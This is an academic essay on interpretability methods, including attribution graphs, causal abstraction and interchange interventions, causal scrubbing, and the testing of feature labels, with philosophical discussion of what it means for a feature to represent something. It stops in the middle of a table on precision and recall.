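The graph omits some important parts of the computation. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so tracing stops wherever they appear. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from. The graph also omits how attention patterns are formed, because the method holds them fixed. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model answered "B", and the graph traced this to an entry that is active on tokens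 following "(B)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right answer, because the model does this through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, several groups have also re-implemented attribution graphs for open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

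### Checking the graph on the original

To test a graph, researchers change the original network's activations along an entry's directions and measure the effects. The test of a direct arrow can hardly fail, because with attention fixed, the arrow from entry A to entry B is calculated from fixed weights, and measuring B's response to a change in A largely repeats that calculation. Ameisen and colleagues say the experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct arrows. If a graph runs from A to B to C and then to a token, the informative result is whether suppressing A changes C and the token.

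They report two broader checks. On 20 prompts, they suppressed every entry in the graph and compared the size of the effect on later entries with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning they pointed in roughly the same direction. The discrepancies compounded over more layers, and the sizes of the changes in the two models came to differ greatly.

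Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this last check, although they reconstruct activations better. The choice between a larger and a smaller transcoder may therefore depend on whether a researcher judges similarity by reconstruction error or by responses to disturbance.

Evidence from single cases is also mixed. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the entries for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the entries for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. They advise taking such numerical explanations "with a grain of salt".

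They also often had to push an entry to a negative multiple of its normal strength, because setting it to zero did too little, and they typically picked the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Both choices make it easier to find an effect. The experiments are good evidence that the main parts of a graph matter in roughly the way it shows, but much weaker evidence for its details.

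### The replacement model as a model organism

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism, a species such as the fruit fly that biologists study in place of one that is harder to work with. In both cases, researchers study a manageable substitute and apply their conclusions to the original by assuming that the two are alike. Šekrst and Geld say that people often question this assumption but seldom test it.

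They object that researchers judge a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, even though two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test. A transcoder could therefore count as faithful even if its readable parts corresponded to nothing in the original.

This description of circuit tracing is a little too simple. A transcoder has to match the output of every MLP, not only the network's final answer, which rules out many alternatives. But matching outputs doesn't establish how each MLP gets from its input to its output, so the same objection applies to each MLP. Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions help. In the Texas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", and a substitute with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the researchers changed directions that the transcoder had supplied, so Šekrst and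 Geld think interventions reduce the problem without removing it.

Flies and humans have common ancestors, so biologists have a reason to expect shared mechanisms before they run any experiments. The only reason to expect a transcoder to resemble a network is that it was trained to, and the training covers only what is in the loss. But findings from a replacement model are easier to check against the original. Biologists study flies partly because they can't do the same experiments on people, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can repeat an experiment on the network itself.

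### Causal abstraction

Matching outputs may not be enough to show that two systems share a mechanism. Causal abstraction states exactly what sharing a mechanism requires. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe it as the theory that a coarser causal model can be a faithful simplification of the true one.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means computing every variable's value, starting from the inputs. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. A neural network and an algorithm proposed to explain it are both causal models, but the network has a very large number of variables (its neurons) and the algorithm has only a few.

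Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. Comparing them takes two maps. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The match is exact if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.

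Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the state of a group of neurons. Then they run it on another input, the base, while forcing that group into the recorded state. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. For a variable $V$ and its group of neurons $G$, the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of all pairs of inputs on which the outputs agree:

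$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = L_{G \leftarrow G(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. The bracket is 1 when the algorithm's output equals the network's translated output, and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to try, researchers take a random sample.

### A network small enough to check by hand

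Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. The task is to say whether $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ are both true or both false. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$, and $B_2$ is 1 if $x_3 = x_4$. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$.

The network gets there by arithmetic. Write $[z]_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The four neurons of the first hidden layer are

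$$h_1 = [x_1 - x_2]_+,\quad h_2 = [x_2 - x_1]_+,\quad h_3 = [x_3 - x_4]_+,\quad h_4 = [x_4 - x_3]_+.$$

When the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. When it differs, one of them is 1. With $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, the rest of the network simplifies to

$$Y = \big[\,|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\,\big]_+.$$

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so $Y = 0$ translates into $C = 1$.

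We now assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$. In the base input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs differ, so the answer is "same relation". In the source input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first pair matches and $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. Forcing those zeros into the base run gives $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $Y = 0.01$, which flips the network's answer to "different relation". In the algorithm, $B_1$ becomes 1 while $B_2$ stays 0, so $C$ becomes 0, which also means "different relation". There are 16 × 16 = 256 such combinations of base and source, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, so the accuracy is 1.

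If a researcher overlooks $h_2$ and assigns only $h_1$ to $B_1$, the outputs agree on 176 of the 256 pairs, and the score drops to 0.69.

The score can also distinguish mechanisms that give identical outputs. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task. Its variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, while $D_2$ computes the answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. This circuit gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, so comparing ordinary outputs would not distinguish it from the two-step algorithm. But nothing depends on $D_1$, so swapping it never changes the output, and assigning it to $B_1$ gives an accuracy of only 0.5.

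Causal abstraction lets researchers test whether a network and an algorithm are similar in structure. The algorithm's variables specify the respects in which the two are supposed to be alike, and interchange intervention accuracy measures how alike they are. Interchange interventions only require access to the network's internal states, whereas Weisberg's formula required a list of the target's mechanisms before anyone could calculate a score.

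Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues recount an earlier attempt on a network trained for the same kind of task, in which no groups of neurons fitted $B_1$ and $B_2$. Rotating the activation space produced new coordinates that did fit them. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by adjusting it until swaps in the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The researcher is then fitting the translation to the explanation under test, and how much freedom the fitting allows matters a great deal.

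### Many explanations with perfect scores

Even without rotations, more than one explanation can get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistently with the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two: "at least one input is on, and not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons with an interchange intervention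 accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. Big networks can't be searched exhaustively, but in one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

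These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another XOR network in full, and some of the entries barely differ. Two of the four algorithms that fit it perfectly are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent and use the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. For one circuit they list 24 labellings, the first two of which differ only in the final gate. The two gates give different outputs only when both of their inputs are 0, which never happens while the network runs normally. An intervention that set both inputs to 0 could distinguish the two labellings.

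That doesn't solve the problem, though. The two algorithms tested on the original XOR network have different intermediate steps, and only one of them computes whether both inputs are on. Both got a perfect score, so the score doesn't show which steps the network takes.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to neurons without transforming the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers may first apply any reversible function $\phi$, which they call an alignment map, to the activations. To make a swap, a researcher applies $\phi$ to the activation, replaces some of the resulting coordinates, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to get an activation the network can use. A rotation is a simple alignment map, but the general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$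 to be simple.

They prove that if $\phi$ can be anything, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, with a perfect score on interchange interventions. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as finite strings of text can.
- Each layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At each layer, for every possible output, some activation leads to it.
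- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each input produces different activations. A complicated enough $\phi$ can identify the input from its activations, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can map to an activation from which the rest of the network produces the output the algorithm requires, since such an activation always exists. The network therefore only has to pass along the results of a computation done by the alignment map.

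The proof shows that such a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. On a version of the task with two pairs, they compared rotations with a flexible map, a reversible neural network. With rotations, the score for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the network had finished using $B_1$ and $B_2$ by then. With the flexible map, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so the scores no longer supported that conclusion. The flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

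They repeated the exercise with Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences about people giving things to each other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the answer should be Juana. The algorithm chooses the answer from the order in which the names recur. With a flexible map, it matched untrained models of every size perfectly, although none of them could do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the algorithm matched them less closely after training than before. Rotations gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

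Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a mathematical counterpart to Goodman's complaint that everything resembles everything. Geiger and colleagues connect it to another old argument, due to Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that nearly any physical object carries out any computation, on a loose enough definition of "carries out". The usual reply was that the object's causal structure must match the computation's. The theorem is troubling because causal abstraction already requires this match.

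### Restricting the map, testing further, or keeping several explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues think this may be advisable when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. But this assumes part of what researchers want to learn from causal abstraction, which is how networks encode features. Linear encoding also has known exceptions, such as some small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using an activation's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. Geiger and colleagues say that no causal variable in a pretrained large language model is known to have a non-linear encoding, while Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding in neural networks strong.

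Even simple maps can mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task. Restricting the maps to simple ones also would not help with the XOR networks, where thousands of explanations passed without any rotation.

Geiger and colleagues respond differently. They accept the theorem and conclude that implementing an algorithm is a weak condition. In their view, showing that a network meets it lets researchers see how they could in principle control the network, but may explain little. By this standard, even the circuit that computes its whole answer in $D_2$ implements the two-step algorithm. To set $B_1$ to 0, researchers fix $D_1$ at 0 and rewrite the rule for $D_2$ so that $D_2$ outputs 1 exactly when the second pair differs. Although this works every time, it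 is strange to call it the circuit's method.

Geiger and colleagues also expect an explanation to predict behaviour in new circumstances. If a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces is really using the two-step algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of shapes and arrows. A language model that has a general procedure for checking whether a price lies in a given range should still succeed when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on variants like this.

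Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that flexible maps can fail this test. A map fitted on one set of names had low accuracy on another. The flexible maps had done well on ordinary held-out examples, so new sentences alone had not exposed the problem. The new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the algorithm.

Another response is to run more interventions and report what they leave undecided. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence normally identifies a class of explanations rather than a single one, so researchers should state which quantity they measured, which interventions they used and which explanations those interventions can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers could require an account of the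 parts an explanation leaves out, with causal evidence that those parts don't matter. They are less hopeful about choosing the simplest explanation. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one, and they doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node.

The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists use both. If the aim is only to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so is enough.

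On the similarity account, both algorithms can model the same network. Someone who offers an XOR algorithm as a model of the network asserts that the network's output responds to certain swaps as the algorithm's does. That can be true of both algorithms, just as water can resemble both a continuous fluid and a collection of molecules. The two conflict only when someone claims that one of them is the algorithm the network runs. That claim is about the network's own steps, and a perfect interchange score is not enough to establish it.

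## Representing a network by hypotheses

On the hypothesis account, every interpretability claim is a sentence or set of sentences about a network, and it represents the network by being true or false of it. For example, the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm describes the network rather than comparing it with something else.

This account easily handles error and direction, two of the problems that Suárez raised for similarity theories. The hypothesis "Claude 3.5 Haiku merely memorised that sentence about Dallas" is about Claude 3.5 Haiku even if it is false, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is not about the hypothesis.

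Researchers often describe feature labels as hypotheses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a "feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior". But many labels are only a word or two long, and a label like "Texas" can stand for several different hypotheses.

### Modelling and direct description

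Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, contrasts two ways of building a theory. His example of modelling comes from the Adriatic. Fishing dropped off there during the First World War, and sharks and rays became more common while squid and several kinds of cod became scarcer. To find out why, the mathematician Vito Volterra imagined a population of prey, $V$, and a population of predators, $P$, that change over time as follows:

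$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ is the rate of capture, and $b$ is the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the average populations, $r/a$ predators and $m/(ab)$ prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is $rb/m$. Fishing lowers $r$ and raises $m$, which lowers the ratio, so less fishing favours the sharks. Volterra derived this for imaginary fish, then argued that the real ones were similar enough for the result to apply to them.

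Dmitri Mendeleev compared elements by atomic weight, combining ratio and crystal form, ignored most of their other properties, and arranged them in the periodic table. From a gap in the table, he predicted an element with an atomic weight of 68 and a specific gravity of 6.0. Gallium, discovered in 1875, has an atomic weight of 69.9 and a specific gravity of 5.96. The table omits many properties, but it describes real elements rather than imaginary ones. Weisberg calls this abstract direct representation.

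Interpretability researchers use both approaches. Circuit tracing resembles Volterra's method because researchers study a replacement model first. A researcher who reports that a neuron responds to Korean text is working more like Mendeleev. The same is true of a researcher who labels an SAE entry, provided the label is meant to describe a direction in the network and not just the SAE.

Weisberg considers whether the model is needed at all, since a description of it that roughly fits the real system could count as a rough description of that system. He replies that modellers spend much of their time studying a model before they know how well it fits, and during that time they are not yet describing the real system. He accepts that once they have found the model similar enough, they may be able to treat its description as an approximate description of the real system.

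That concession suggests that the two accounts fit together, with similarity explaining how researchers arrive at the hypothesis they end up asserting. When they first draw an attribution graph, it describes the replacement model, and they can only hope that the original works the same way. After Claude 3.5 Haiku itself has answered "Sacramento", they can state a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku without mentioning the replacement model.

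The philosopher Arnon Levy goes further in *Modeling without models* (2014), arguing that models are direct but simplified representations of their targets. On this view, Volterra's equations describe the fish in the Adriatic, though inaccurately in many ways. In *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, Levy illustrates the idea with an example from Kendall Walton. Someone who asks where the town of Crotone is may be told that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener has to think of Italy as a boot, but the answer is about Italy and involves no actual boot.

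Levy favors direct description mainly because it doesn't require an imaginary system. This argument is weak for replacement models, which are real programs. It is stronger for an algorithm that exists only as a few boxes on a page, because that is easy to read as a simplified description of the network.

Levy also reports an objection from Roman Frigg and James Nguyen that some models don't describe any particular target. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* may be an example, since they were not built to describe any one language model. Levy considers the dispute open, but it matters less for claims about a specific trained network, because those claims always have a target.

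### What "a Texas feature" could mean

Suppose a researcher writes that feature $f$ is a Texas feature. This could mean at least four things, roughly from the least to the most demanding:

- $f$ is active when the text mentions Texas.
- $f$ is active only when the text mentions Texas.
- Changing $f$ changes the network's Texas-related output.
- The network uses $f$ to stand for Texas.

A feature $f$ can be active nearly every time Texas comes up without being specific to Texas. Suppose one passage in a thousand mentions Texas, and $f$ is active on 95% of those passages and 1% of the rest. In a million passages, it is active on 950 that mention Texas and 9,990 that don't, so fewer than 9% of the passages that activate it mention Texas.

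Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions that predict what activates a feature from descriptions that predict what it contributes to the output. The two can differ. For example, a feature that makes the network write "Texas" might be active just before the word appears, in a text that has not yet mentioned the state.

Researchers test claims about a feature's effect on output by changing the feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". This is evidence that the feature can influence the output in a way that fits its label. But the network never activates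 the feature that strongly on its own, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does.

Even an intervention that works at normal strengths can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, and a small invented case illustrates it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. Coordinate $u$ is 1 for cities in Texas and 0 for cities in California, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate $v$ is always 0 on ordinary inputs, though later layers would produce "Austin" if it rose above 0.3. The network normally produces its answers without relying on either coordinate.

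A researcher picks the direction halfway between the two axes and copies the component along it from a Dallas prompt's activation, (1, 0), into an Oakland prompt's activation, (0, 0). The Oakland activation becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the network outputs "Austin". The direction correlates with Texas, and changing the activation along it changes the output as predicted, but the network doesn't use the direction to work out capitals.

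The opposite error is also possible. If two features do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though the network uses both.

### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for a part of a model to represent a learned concept:

- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
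- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.

These conditions cover the claims that $f$ is active when the text mentions Texas and that changing $f$ changes Texas-related output. As worded, they don't require $f$ to be active only on Texas. Without that requirement, a network's entire first layer meets both conditions for addition, since it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't add without it. It also meets them for Texas and every other concept the network handles. Freiesleben probably wants something stricter, because he complains that single units often coactivate only weakly with the concepts they supposedly represent.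 Adding "and mostly inactive otherwise" would exclude the first layer.

Meeting the conditions also doesn't show that the network itself uses $f$ to stand for Texas. Freiesleben says he means representation in the scientific sense, in which the variable $m$ in Newton's law of gravity represents mass even though the equation itself has no concept of mass.

Ronge and colleagues use the two conditions as a working test for SAE features. An automated label is based only on when a feature is active, so by this test it can at most be evidence of coactivation.

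### Picking out a state without saying what it does

A sentence about a feature can be true or false only if it refers to something in the network. The logician Gottlob Frege showed that two descriptions can refer to the same thing in different ways. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people needed astronomy to discover this. Similarly, "the direction most active on passages about Texas" and "the direction whose removal stops the model from naming Austin" might refer to the same direction, but it takes an experiment to find out.

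Saul Kripke added, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), that a description can settle what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. One of his examples is Neptune. Before anyone had knowingly observed it, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier identified it as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus. This description picked out the planet without specifying what it was made of. If something had knocked Neptune off course long ago, so that it never disturbed Uranus, it would still have been the same planet.

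"The Texas feature" often works like the name "Neptune". A researcher finds the direction that is most active on passages about Texas and calls it the Texas feature. If later tests show that the direction responds to cowboys anywhere, the phrase still refers to it. So two researchers can disagree about whether the Texas feature has anything to do with Texas and still be talking about the same direction.

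"The Texas feature" can be a name for a particular direction, but it can also be short for "whichever direction handles Texas". If developers train the network further and a different direction comes to handle Texas, the description refers to the new direction, while the name still refers to the old one, which now does nothing.

Identifying the right direction also doesn't settle what it represents. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, builds on Frege's distinction between a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) and its meaning. Researchers usually infer what a feature represents from examples, but these are a small part of an extension, and many meanings fit the same examples. Räz suggests that an image network may represent what people see as a plane as a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

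### The dog feature that fires on a fox

Suppose an image network has a feature labelled "dog", and the feature becomes active on a picture of a fox. Whether this counts against the label depends on what the label was supposed to mean. The network might have misclassified the fox as a dog, in which case the label could be exactly right.

| What "dog feature" means | What follows if it fires on a fox |
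|---|---|
| It is active on dogs | Nothing, since the claim was only about dogs |
| It is active only on dogs | The label is false |
| Changing it changes dog-related output | Nothing directly, but the feature should push the output for this picture towards dogs |
| The network uses it to stand for dogs | Either the label is false or the network has misrepresented the fox |

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue that introduces the problem to interpretability researchers, gives the example of someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If a mental state means whatever reliably causes it, this person's "horse" state means "horse, or cow at night". But then the person has made no mistake, because a cow at night fits that meaning. Likewise, if a feature's content is whatever activates it,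 the network can never misrepresent the fox.

People who claim that a network uses a feature to stand for dogs need a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the feature's activations. Without one, they could dismiss any counterexample as the network's mistake, so no evidence could refute their claim.

The dialogue presents one candidate, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive, and a heart that stops still has that function. By analogy, a feature stands for dogs if training shaped it to detect dogs, even if it sometimes fires on foxes. Researchers would then have to study training as well as the finished network. Even that may not settle the fox case. If the training pictures contained no foxes, a detector for dogs and a detector for dogs and foxes would have done equally well, so training could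 not have favoured either.

A commenter on the dialogue proposes looking at predictions instead. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse expects to see a horse when a flashlight comes on, and is wrong. One could check whether the image network goes on to treat the fox as a dog, for instance by naming a dog breed in a caption. One could also show it clearer pictures. If the feature fires on 40% of blurry foxes but only 2% of sharp ones, the network is probably making a mistake that better information corrects. If it fires on 90% of both, "dog or fox" is the better label.

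This proposal is easier to apply to a trained network, because researchers can run the tests without reconstructing the network's history. It still leaves borderline cases, such as a feature that fires on half of the sharp fox pictures and weakly affects the caption. There may be no fact about whether such a feature stands for dogs, even though there are facts about when it fires and what it changes.

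### Diagrams, idealisations and approximate truth

One objection to the hypothesis account is that much of what researchers produce is not sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists diagrams, graphs and linguistic assertions as different kinds of scientific representation. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson likewise distinguishes models, which misrepresent by being inaccurate, from theories, which misrepresent by being false.

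A defender can reply that a diagram makes a claim only once someone explains how to read it, and that the explanation turns it into sentences. In the Dallas diagram, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" means that suppressing one group of features weakens the other. Similarly, a vector is not true or false by itself, but the sentence "adding this vector makes the model write in French" is true or false. The word "this" refers to several thousand numbers that would be impractical to list, so the sentence points to a direction without describing it.

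The reply shows that researchers could put a diagram's content into sentences, but not that they think in sentences. An attribution graph with thousands of arrows would become thousands of sentences, and people would lose the overview that made the graph useful. That is a good reason to draw graphs, but the same standard of correctness applies to the graph and the sentences.

A more serious worry is that simplified explanations are strictly false. For example, "The model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin" leaves out the shortcut the model also uses. In *Models, Fictions & Realism*, Levy answers that a false description can still give people true beliefs. The description of T. H. Huxley as "Darwin's bulldog" is literally false, but people learn something true about him from it. In *Modeling without models*, Levy also draws on Stephen Yablo's notion of partial truth, on which a false statement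 can be true in part. "The model uses only the two-step path" is false if the model also uses a shortcut, but it can still be true that the model uses the two-step path.

Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, doesn't think it is enough to find something true in an idealised model, because the model's successful predictions might depend on its false parts. He asks for evidence that the model would still make those predictions if its false assumptions were different. For circuit tracing, researchers could build several replacement models with different dictionary sizes, or group the features differently, and check whether each one still predicts "Sacramento". If only one did, its prediction might be correct only because of how that model happened to be built.

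The remaining option is to call simplified explanations approximately true, but this may bring similarity back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains why approximate truth is hard to define. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing true ones. Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. One popular alternative is to measure how closely the world a theory describes resembles the actual world.

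The capitals network, for example, has a rule from city to state, a rule from state to capital, and a shortcut. The hypothesis that it has the two rules but no shortcut gets one of these three facts wrong. The hypothesis that it has only the shortcut gets two wrong, so it is further from the truth.

However, the result depends on which facts count as basic. Suppose we ask three different questions. Does the network have both rules or neither? Does it have the shortcut? Does it have both the state-to-capital rule and the shortcut, or neither? The answers to these questions determine the answers to the original three, and vice versa. But "two rules but no shortcut" is now wrong on two questions and "only the shortcut" is wrong on one, so the ranking is reversed.

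So the hypothesis account still faces the problem that Weisberg's formula faced, of choosing which features to count. But it doesn't need a second system, because it compares the network as it is with the network as a sentence describes it. Researchers can often avoid the problem of choosing features by stating the tolerance in the claim. For example, "The two-step rule gives the network's answer for at least 85% of cities" is either true or false, like Giere's theoretical hypotheses.

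### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to make hypotheses about networks precise enough to test automatically. A hypothesis in this format has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that is supposed to explain it, and a map that matches each node of the simpler graph to a part of the network. Together, these parts imply which changes inside the network should make no difference.

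Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the network passes on only which state a city is in. Then that part's activation for Dallas should be interchangeable with its activation for Houston. The test replaces many activations at once, choosing the replacements at random from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts left out of the hypothesis receive activations from arbitrary inputs, so omitting a part amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter.

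If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. Researchers can express the result as the share of performance that survives. If the loss is 1.0 for the intact network, 3.0 when its outputs are shuffled among inputs, and 1.4 after scrubbing, the share is

$$\frac{3.0 - 1.4}{3.0 - 1.0} = 0.8.$$

An interchange intervention usually checks whether a swap changes the answer as predicted, while causal scrubbing checks whether swaps that should be harmless are. Causal scrubbing is therefore good at catching hypotheses that overlook something. If the part also passes on the size of the city, and later layers use it, replacing Dallas with a small Texan town will harm the network's performance.

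The test is worse at catching hypotheses that draw too many distinctions. The claim that the part transmits the exact city would also pass, because the test would only ever replace Dallas with Dallas. The test also uses only how a hypothesis sorts inputs, so "the city is in Texas" and "the city is in the state whose capital is Austin" get the same score, although only the second mentions the answer the network is meant to produce.

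## Testing a feature label as a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing tests hypotheses about whole computations, and a person has to write out each hypothesis. A feature label is a smaller hypothesis, but a single SAE can have millions of features to label. Researchers therefore use language models to write most of the labels and do much of the testing.

### Automatic labels and their scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons, and others later extended it to SAE features. It has three steps:

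1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 reads the label and some passages without the real activations, and guesses how active the neuron is on each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. This is the label's score, and a score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

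Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 guesses 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though GPT-4 missed the weaker activation.

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring labels could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because "they are simply describing a correlation". If every passage about coffee in the sample came from a café review, for example, the labels "coffee" and "café reviews" would score about equally well.

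Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, changed the second language model's task. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that a good label should mainly distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. In their detection test, a language model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. If the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, the model should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked. Another test, embedding scoring, turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers and checks, without a judge, whether the label is closer to the passages that activate the feature.

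These tests take less compute than guessing every activation, so researchers can include weakly activating passages. But Paulo and colleagues found that the original score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing and only 0.44 with detection. The choice of test therefore partly determines which explanations look best, as it does with the rival measures for comparing networks with brains.

### Precision, recall and the strongest activations

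A good score can be misleading. Suppose a feature labelled "coffee" is active on 80 of 1,000 passages, and 60 of those 80 are about coffee. If 200 of the 1,000 passages are about coffee, the feature is inactive on 140 of them.

| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
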